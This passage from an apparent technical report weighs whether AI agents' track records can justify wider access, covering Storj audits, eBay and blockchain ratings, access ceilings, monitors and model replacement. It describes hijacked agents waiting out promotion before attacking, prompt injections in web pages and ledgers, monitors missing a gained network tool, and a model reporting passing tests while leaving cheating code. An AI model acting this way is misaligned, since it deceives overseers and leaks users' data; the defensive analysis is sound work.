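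In a note accompanying the change, Storj attributes it to complaints that extreme swings in score were disqualifying nodes unfairly. The change also reset the score of every node still in the network, because scores under the old and new settings were not comparable. The engineer at first thought a reset would be unfair to nodes with strong records. The reset also gave bad nodes a fresh start, although the new settings would soon catch the worst of them.

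Forum posts are the main record of what happened next. In *New audit scoring is live*, one operator reports that a node's audit score, which had jumped between 85 and 100, now stays at about 99.85. Another post in the thread describes an operator with dozens of nodes on one server that had previously lost more than 4% of their data. The disqualifications followed after 4.5 hours. These are individual cases, and the percentages in the table come from simulations, so neither shows how often Storj disqualifies a good node.

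Some operators were more worried about temporary faults. A loose cable can make every file look missing, and one operator estimated that a busy node could fail 40 audits in about ten minutes. A small node might take weeks to go through that many. SafeFlow's window also counts operations instead of days, so a busy agent could complete its 49 clean operations in an hour. A minimum period, like the 21 days in Storj's vetting, would prevent that.

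Storage suits a Beta score unusually well. Satellites usually audit a node at least once an hour, and one operator counted 1,426 audits in a day. A computer can check whether a piece is intact, and the node doesn't choose which piece it must produce. Most importantly, the audit tests the task the node is trusted with, which is keeping files. The price agent's record on public pages doesn't test how it would handle private data.

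A failure also does little harm. BrightSilence considers a file segment that has 48 pieces left and can be rebuilt from any 29 of them. If every node had lost 5% of its pieces, the chance of losing the segment would be about 1.6 in ten trillion. This assumes that nodes lose pieces independently, which would not hold for dozens of nodes on one server. Still, the network can tolerate nodes that fail 2% of the time because it can rebuild a missing piece from the others, whereas the retailer can't undo the leak of an order history.

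### Reputations built and spent on eBay

Storj's nodes mostly fail because disks fail, but sellers on eBay can also decide to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe the good ratings behind the attempted $135,805 painting sale as an asset that its owner can cash in. This one attempted fraud does not show how often sellers use good ratings this way.

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed a panel of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings had much less effect.

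Those later ratings also arrived 25% faster than the first, which is evidence against a fixed success rate, at least for people. An earlier version of Cabral and Hortaçsu's paper models a seller who makes less effort after their reputation is damaged, which leads to more complaints. But buyers might complain more readily about a seller who already has a negative rating, or the seller's circumstances might have got worse. A demoted agent wouldn't necessarily make less effort, but whatever caused its first violation, such as a corrupted memory, could well cause another.

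Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving, they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This could happen because some sellers stopped caring about their reputations once they planned to quit, or because some fell ill, sent their parcels late and then gave up. The data don't establish how much of the average decline in conduct before exit is deliberate.

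In the earlier version, Cabral and Hortaçsu also discuss sellers who first build a reputation as buyers. A buyer can collect favourable ratings by doing little more than paying on time, and then use that record to sell. Their model predicts that better sellers have more to gain from this, and they report that their evidence is broadly consistent with the model.

### Ratings of agents on public blockchains

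eBay ratings at least follow a transaction, but ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, lets almost anyone rate an agent without having dealt with it. The standard bars only the agent's registered owner and operators, and an owner can get around this by opening a new blockchain account.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, a total of about 173,000 agents and 155,000 feedback records. To find fake reviewers, the researchers looked up which account first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, followed the chain of funding back to its root, and flagged groups of reviewers with a common source.

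| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These results are measured, but coordination is only inferred from shared funding, because unrelated people can receive their first coins from the same exchange or sponsor. The researchers found other signs of automation, such as reviewers who went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and labels, and one reviewer who rated a single agent 1,181 times. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment authorization that reports the same figures, calls the flagged reviewers participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns", which seems appropriately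 cautious.

SENTINEL's *Recomputable Trust*, a vendor's white paper, says that 59–91% of reviewers "exhibited coordinated Sybil behavior". The study's abstract uses similar words, but the three markets differed in ways these percentages don't show. The 59% figure comes from a market with only 76 reviewers, about 45 of whom were flagged. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points out of 100 on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base.

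The ratings lack evidence regardless of who is flagged. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment normally required to buy an agent's services there.

The ratings are also easy to manipulate. For labels with a 100-point scale, one additional top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. Other labels had no fixed scale, so one extreme value could lower the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 records, from 99.9 to zero.

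A Beta score would prevent that last problem, because each report could add only one unit. It would do little about fabricated praise, because no formula can make up for evidence that is so cheap to invent. Going from no record to a score above 0.98 takes 49 good reports, which would cost about $2.70 in fees on Ethereum and 13 cents on Base.

ERC-8004's specification warns against using a plain average of all feedback and leaves it to other services to filter the reviewers, so the study measures unfiltered feedback rather than finished scores. The study also doesn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the ratings. The market was still young, and only 3% to 15% of registered agents had both a valid registration file and a listed service, so most registrations did not belong to working agents.

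SENTINEL proposes scoring wallets on verifiable actions, such as paying and delivering. It argues that requiring a payment before each rating would not be enough, because colluding agents could pay each other. Its score for buyers gives up to 30 of 100 points for time in the market, and a wallet reaches that maximum after 90 days, however many payments it makes. One verified incident caps the score at 35, and two cap it at 15. These rules would make it harder to farm trust quickly with small payments, although someone could open many wallets at once and wait.

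The white paper goes too far when it claims that if the only way to game a system is to behave well, "the system is not gamed; it is working". The men with the fake painting had made honest sales, so a perfectly accurate log of those sales would have been just as strong a recommendation.

### Copies of one model as witnesses

A clean record from many agents is more convincing than one from a single agent only if the agents could have failed separately. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent and has judged from their records that each has a 1% chance of obeying a malicious instruction on a web page. If the copies failed independently, about ten would obey it, and it would be practically impossible for 500 to do so.

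But copies of one model are likely to read the page in much the same way, so an instruction that works on one may well work on hundreds. Even if 1% were a fair estimate of one copy's failure rate on an ordinary day, it would not help predict how many copies would fail together.

Differences in their tasks could lead some copies to ignore the instruction. In a reliability calculation, though, 500 failures with a single cause are closer to one event than to 500 separate ones.

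The same caution applies to good behaviour. If the retailer runs 20 copies of the price agent and each completes 49 clean operations, the pooled record of 980 gives a score of 0.999. If the correlation between any two operations is 0.05, the 980 operations provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent ones. The score is then about 0.95, and adding more copies would barely change it.

Copies of one model are even less reliable as judges of each other. If three verifiers each miss one violation in five and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same violation less than 1% of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Counting reports from three copies that read the same log is close to counting one report three times, which breaks the independence condition in Jøsang and Ismail.

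An operator could use verifiers built on different models, although these may also share weaknesses. Counting a violation against every copy of an agent would also help. SafeFlow's rule demotes only the agent that committed the violation. If a trick on a web page caused one copy to leak data, the operator should restrict the other copies until someone has found the cause.

### Violations after promotion

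An operator deciding whether to use a promotion score would benefit most from knowing how often promoted agents break the rules at their new level. Storj's documents give settings and simulations but not the share of vetted nodes that later lose data. AWS describes a design, and the ERC-8004 study measures ratings without tracking what happened to people who relied on them. Cabral and Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time, but a higher score there didn't give sellers a new level of access.

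A useful report of violations after promotion would include how many agents were promoted, how many operations they carried out at the new level and how many violations were found there. It would also need to include how closely the agents were monitored, because designs such as AWS's check agents less as they move up. If the true violation rate stayed at 2% but the share of violations detected fell from 80% to 20%, the recorded rate would fall from 1.6% to 0.4%, and promotion would appear to have made the agents safer.

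The retailer could start collecting this figure itself while releasing order histories in small batches, as long as it kept checking promoted agents as closely as before. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 would still take about 3,000 independent clean operations, or about 6,000 if the verifier caught only half the violations.

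## Whether a track record can serve as a security control

Nobody has published violation rates for promoted agents, so designers of access schemes argue largely from principle about whether a good record should give an agent more access. Most accept that a record is some evidence of reliability, but they disagree about how far an operator can rely on it when someone is trying to abuse the agent. As before, figures below without a named source are calculations.

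### The case for earned access

When an operator fixes an agent's permissions in advance, broad permissions let a hijacked agent do nearly anything, while narrow ones stop an honest agent halfway through useful work. Even a sensible permission can be dangerous. In an example from *SoK*, an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

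*SoK* also uses a theorem to argue that fixed permissions cannot govern language-model agents. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action, because such a program would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a permission can block an action without predicting whether an agent will attempt it, as when software refuses every request for a file outside one folder. The email example is the better argument, since a fixed permission on the mailbox can't distinguish between the two uses.

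The operator could ask a person to approve each step. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, compares this with Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked through without reading.

A blog essay, *Earned, Not Configured*, argues that operators already have better information than the guess someone made at deployment. An agent may run for months and produce thousands of observations without any change to its configuration, though no company would treat a new employee that way. The essay proposes promoting a class of actions after a minimum number of actions and a minimum period without an incident. The system nominates the class for promotion, a person decides, and any incident demotes it immediately. Actions that are harder to undo get closer supervision, and a person must be involved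 in any action whose only remedy is an apology.

This is a good argument for reading the record, but the essay doesn't claim that the record is enough. The organisation decides in advance the most autonomy an agent can have for each class of actions, and the record only determines how much of that autonomy the agent gets.

### Evidence produced by the agent that benefits

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, published in July 2026, accepts gradual promotion but rejects test results, error rates and execution histories as the only security boundary. Its main objection is that this evidence often comes from the same session that would gain wider access because of it.

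The paper makes the objection precise by defining the access an agent could reach if it did whatever the promotion rule rewards. The calculation starts with the agent's initial access, adds every level for which some available course of action would produce the qualifying evidence, and repeats with the wider access until nothing new appears. If the agent can produce the evidence for every level, the result includes the top one, and the system guarantees no more than if the operator had granted that level on the first day. The paper describes the guarantee as "the highest stage its own conduct can reach", whatever stage the agent occupies now.

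In SafeFlow, that stage is level 1. At equal weights, the qualifying evidence is 49 clean operations, which an agent can accumulate through harmless work without forging anything. An attacker who controls the agent through a poisoned memory can wait for it to build this record, and SafeFlow's verifier could label every operation correctly and still promote the agent. Promotion also requires a task that stalls for lack of access, but anyone who can send the agent work can supply one.

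This result shows what an agent could do, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. On the first attempt, the threshold blocks most agents that break a rule at random in 5% of their operations, but it doesn't stop an agent whose controller waits for the promotion before attacking. A track record can therefore protect an operator much better against carelessness than against a deliberate attack.

Promotion can protect against an attack only if it depends on something the agent cannot bring about. The paper's examples include an outside attestation, a human countersignature, a calendar date and an evaluation that the agent cannot run on itself. The paper proves that the agent cannot gain access that requires such a condition while the condition is unmet.

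A waiting period protects the data only while it lasts. A countersignature adds little if the reviewer signs whenever the score exceeds 0.98, because the outcome then again depends on the agent's conduct. The schemes by Sato and gomission.ai, which require human approval, have this weakness if the reviewer sees only the scores. An outside test gives the reviewer new evidence, but a hijacked agent that recognises the test could behave well during it.

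### A ceiling that the record cannot raise

The paper's remedy is to fix a ceiling when the user first grants access. If *B* is the set of effects that the ceiling allows and $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the access proposed at time *t*, the agent receives only what the two have in common:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The system can reduce access at any time, but it needs evidence to increase access or to exchange one kind for another. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

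With the ceiling in place, the track record doesn't have to withstand an attack, because even a completely false one can only raise the agent to a limit the user has already accepted. An operator can therefore use ordinary success rates to decide how much access to allow below the ceiling, which can reduce average exposure and the number of approval requests.

An agent's access tends to rise gradually to its ceiling and stay there, because its past record continues to justify it. The paper recommends taking back access the agent hasn't used for a while. This lowers average exposure but not the worst case, since the agent can earn the access again the same way.

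Whether a track record can serve as a security control depends on the highest access level an agent can earn, and the paper gives no general method for choosing that limit. SafeFlow has a limit, because no agent can reach the verifier's level 0, but a limit that still allows access to every customer record offers the retailer little protection.

### What the proof assumes

The paper proves that an agent's effects stay within the ceilings users have issued, no matter how the agent changes. The proof assumes that a monitor checks every protected effect, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that a sub-agent never gets more access than its parent. Each action must also be valid under a single grant, so an agent can't combine two narrow grants to justify one action. The most demanding assumption is that the monitor never underestimates what the agent can do.

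The paper gives a counterexample to show why the proof needs that last assumption. A user allows a coding agent to edit files and run tests, but not to use the network. The agent's software then reloads its configuration and gains a network tool, but does not notify the monitor. When the agent runs a test and sends the output to a remote server, the monitor treats this as an ordinary test and allows it. The agent can repeat this without limit. The monitor has applied its rule correctly, but to outdated information about the agent. The paper reports no measurements of how often real monitors miss such changes.

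A bigger problem for the retailer is that the theorem covers single effects, not their combinations. Reading an order history and requesting a competitor's web page could both fall within the ceiling, but together they can leak data, because a web address can carry a customer's name and purchases to whoever runs the site. The paper acknowledges this limit and says that confidentiality also requires tracking where information flows. Even a short list of permitted actions may therefore fail to prevent the violation the retailer fears most.

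### Whether the record still applies after a change

A track record describes an agent as it was when the record was made. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* defines the agent as the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and sub-agents. Each access grant lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid, and any other change suspends it, even if the agent requests nothing unusual. A grant can also become outdated when the agent stays the same but its task changes, for instance from testing code to publishing it. The price agent's move from public pages to order histories is also a change of task.

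*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes recording the conditions behind each piece of evidence about an agent, so that when something changes, the operator can reconsider only the conclusions it affects. For example, an evaluation of a trading agent in calm markets remains accurate during a market crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits or allow it only to make recommendations. A prototype followed these rules in scenario tests with a simulated broker, but the tests don't establish whether anyone can list all the conditions on which a language model's good behaviour depends.

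A track record is especially hard to rely on when an agent's model is replaced. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role description and the same memories of resisting pressure. The models then faced multiple-choice decisions in 12 regulated fields, some under pressure from a deadline or a manager, and had their first answers challenged. Over 5,760 runs, some replacements changed the agent's compliance significantly and others did not. The shared description and memories helped one model considerably and made almost no difference to the other two.

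Every model also promised full compliance beforehand, so asking the new model about its intentions would have revealed nothing. The models made these choices in written scenarios rather than by acting with tools, and none had accumulated the memories itself. Even so, the results are good evidence against assuming that a track record still applies after the model is replaced because the files around it are the same.

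*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how a clean record can hide a weakness that appears only with another model. The agent in the study had notes containing login details, some of which belonged to the wrong person, and four overlapping written safeguards told it how to avoid using those. In one experiment, an automatic improvement process deleted three of the four safeguards, and the tests showed no new harm because the remaining one still worked. The resulting agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the original model, 57.5% with a weaker model, and at most 5% with each of two stronger models. A Beta score for the original agent would have given little sign of this weakness.

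#### Reset, discount or re-test

An operator who replaces a model can discard the record, keep part of it or test the new agent. Suppose the price agent has a full window of 100 clean operations and a score of 0.990.

Discarding the record returns the score to 0.5, and the agent needs 49 clean operations to pass the threshold again. *Earned, Not Configured* objects that discarding months of evidence would make upgrades impractical for an organisation. A reset can also erase violations, which makes a model change another opportunity for whitewashing. But a reset is the safest choice if nobody can test the new model, provided the agent loses its access along with its score.

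Partially discounting an agent's record can have little effect on its access. If the operator keeps half of the record, the score is 51/52, or 0.981, and the agent retains its access. The agent loses access only if the operator keeps 48% or less.

Discounting also misrepresents the uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found that a replacement may or may not change behaviour, depending on the pair of models. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new agent still breaks a rule in 1% of its operations and a 10% chance that it now does so in 20%. The probability that its next operation is clean is

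$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.971$$

which is below the threshold. Keeping 90% of the old record instead gives a score of 91/92, or 0.989, and the agent passes. A smaller number of clean operations doesn't express the possibility that the new agent is much worse.

*Earned, Not Configured* proposes testing for that possibility directly by rerunning important cases from the old record on the new model and comparing the results. Fourteen independent tests would expose an agent with a 20% violation rate 96% of the time. Exposing one with a 5% rate at least 95% of the time would take 59 tests, and rare leaks could still go undetected. The operator can run the tests before replacing the model, so a reliable agent need not lose any working time.

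The tests should also include unfinished work from the previous model. In an experiment from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models took over sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. After one takeover, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that all tests passed without removing a line of code that cheated on a test, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line. In a similar task, Astra did not fix a test that the earlier model had altered, but Opus restored it. A new model that behaves well in a fresh session may therefore continue its predecessor's misconduct.

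The results of So and colleagues suggest testing the agent with each safeguard removed in turn, to see whether it depends on just one. That takes more work, but re-testing is still the best of the three responses when good tests exist. Until the results are in, the operator can limit the new agent to tasks where failure would do little harm.

### Mandatory checks

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes making some checks mandatory, so that a good result elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. The agent may act only if every applicable check passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. For a medication order, for example, the patient's list of current medicines must be up to date, and a qualified clinician must be available to review the order. If nobody can review it in time, the system delays or stops the order and never approves it automatically.

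The score that Zabolotnii criticises adds up weighted warning signs about a single action and blocks the action when the total reaches a threshold, so it is not a track record. In one vendor's introductory example, the threshold is 0.6 and the largest weight is 0.45, so no single warning can block an action, however certain it is.

Zabolotnii tested a score and a set of mandatory checks on constructed cases of coding agents trying to write files. With weights and a threshold taken from the vendor's example, the score allowed 56 of 63 actions that the policy required it to block, while the checks allowed none. After tuning, the score made exactly the same decisions as the checks. For warnings that are either on or off, Zabolotnii proves that the two agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which means any single warning is enough to block the action.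 The proof assumes that each warning occurs alone in at least one case.

The checks did worse on 79 harmful cases that another vendor's language model wrote from the policy, without seeing the software. Excluding cases the detectors were not meant to catch, the checks allowed 16 of 62, or 26%. The tuned score allowed the same 16, because both rules rely on the detectors and no detector flagged these cases. In the first set, the checks also wrongly refused two of 87 safe cases because they contained harmless text that resembled a secret.

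A Beta score also lets good results offset bad ones. Under SafeFlow's promotion rule, for example, 99 successes can outweigh a violation. Under Zabolotnii's proposal, a track record could still influence how work is routed, such as which agent gets a task, but it couldn't authorise an action.

Zabolotnii also ties each human approval to the exact versions the reviewer saw. The approval lapses if the rules, the agent's software or the content of the action changes before the action takes place. This handles model replacement more simply than estimating how much of an old approval still applies. However, in a final test with 72 simulated attempts to merge code, an ordinary system with the same checks and memory of past approvals performed exactly as well. The benefit comes from suitable checks and tracking changes, which other designs can also provide.

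### Giving each task less access

Cloudflare's proposal is meant to make it less important to decide whether an agent is trustworthy. Silverlock gives each task its own temporary access, limited to what an approved template, the person who started the task and the owner of the data all allow. The access expires when the task ends, and a good record can't widen it before then.

The system can further restrict an agent's access after it reads protected data. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent collects a payment report and compares it with two internal ledgers. Before releasing the report to the agent, the system closes the connections to the payment company and its support service. The agent then reads a malicious note in one of the ledgers, with instructions to attach customers' account histories to a support case. It tries to do so, but the connection is already closed. It can still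 post its results to the finance team in a fixed format of numbers without free text.

Silverlock addresses the combination that the ceiling theorem leaves open, in which an agent can both contact the outside company and read private data. It allows both actions, but not in an order that lets the agent send the data out. The protection fails if an approved destination is compromised or the agent finds a route that the system doesn't control. Silverlock also acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work, but reports no measurements of how much.

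Track records are still useful between tasks, when the system can use its logs to suggest removing unused permissions or adding ones needed for successful work. A person must approve any addition. Silverlock rightly treats this evidence with caution, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

### Separate records for separate work

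A single score can still mislead the person who approves additional access. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate record for each type of task, including how rigorously the results were verified. Software then uses the relevant record to assign work and set access.

In one example, an agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests. A second agent has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with experts reviewing the audits. For a new security audit, a single Beta score over all these tasks would favour the first agent, by 0.92 to 0.86. Separate records for each type of task would favour the second, because the first agent's debugging doesn't count towards security work and only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks.

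The second agent may be the better choice, but that doesn't make it safe. Its Beta score for security audits is about 0.83, and with only 30 audits its true success rate could easily be close to 0.7. Chishti and colleagues describe a concept without testing it. They also rank types of verification without saying how many automated tests equal one expert review, so an operator who wants to weight the evidence has to make up the weights.

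The retailer's price agent would have no track record with customer data, and it couldn't start to build one without some access to that data or a realistic test.

### One request for customer records

Suppose the retailer has 200,000 order histories and wants to refund 40 customers who paid more than a competitor's price. The price agent has completed 100 operations on public pages without incident and requests access to the histories. The table compares three ways to decide whether to grant access, with limits chosen for illustration.

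| Rule | What the agent may read | Possible harm if the score is wrong | Cost to a reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta threshold of 0.98 | All 200,000 histories, now and in later tasks | The agent could leak all of them | None for this request |
| Fixed ceiling | At most 500 histories, with no web access after it opens the first | The agent could misuse 500 histories inside the company | It cannot open a 501st history or look up a missing price |
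| Mandatory checks | A history only if it belongs to one of the 40 customers and every other check passes | The agent could do any harm that the checks fail to detect | Wrong refusals and time waiting for reviewers |

The threshold burdens a reliable agent least because it grants all access at once. For the same reason, demotion after the first leak could come too late.

The ceiling limits the loss only if the agent has no way around the monitor. The monitor also has to close the web connection, as Cloudflare's design does, or the agent could put data from the 500 histories into web addresses. So the agent must finish looking up competitors' prices before it opens any history. If it misses a price, it has to start a new task, however good its record is.

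A track record can still be useful within that ceiling. The retailer could release 40 of the 500 customer histories first, then the rest if the agent handles those without problems. A common fault might then show up while only 40 customers are at risk. An attacker who waits for the full release could still reach all 500, so the retailer should set the ceiling at a loss it could accept even if the record turned out to be worthless.

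Mandatory checks don't use the score, so a wrong score can't weaken them, but their detectors can miss leaks. Zabolotnii measured a 26% chance of an attempted leak getting through. At that rate, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. The 26% figure comes from invented coding attacks, and the rate for customer records may be much higher or lower. A simple check against a list of 40 customer numbers should be far more dependable than a detector that searches text for secrets.

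Wrong refusals can also accumulate. If they were independent and occurred at the rate in the first coding test (two in 87), a perfectly reliable agent that opened 40 histories would have a 61% chance of being refused at least once. A refusal might delay a refund by a few hours while someone checks the case. The same delay in a hospital could harm a patient, so the operator would need a safe way to proceed when a check fails.
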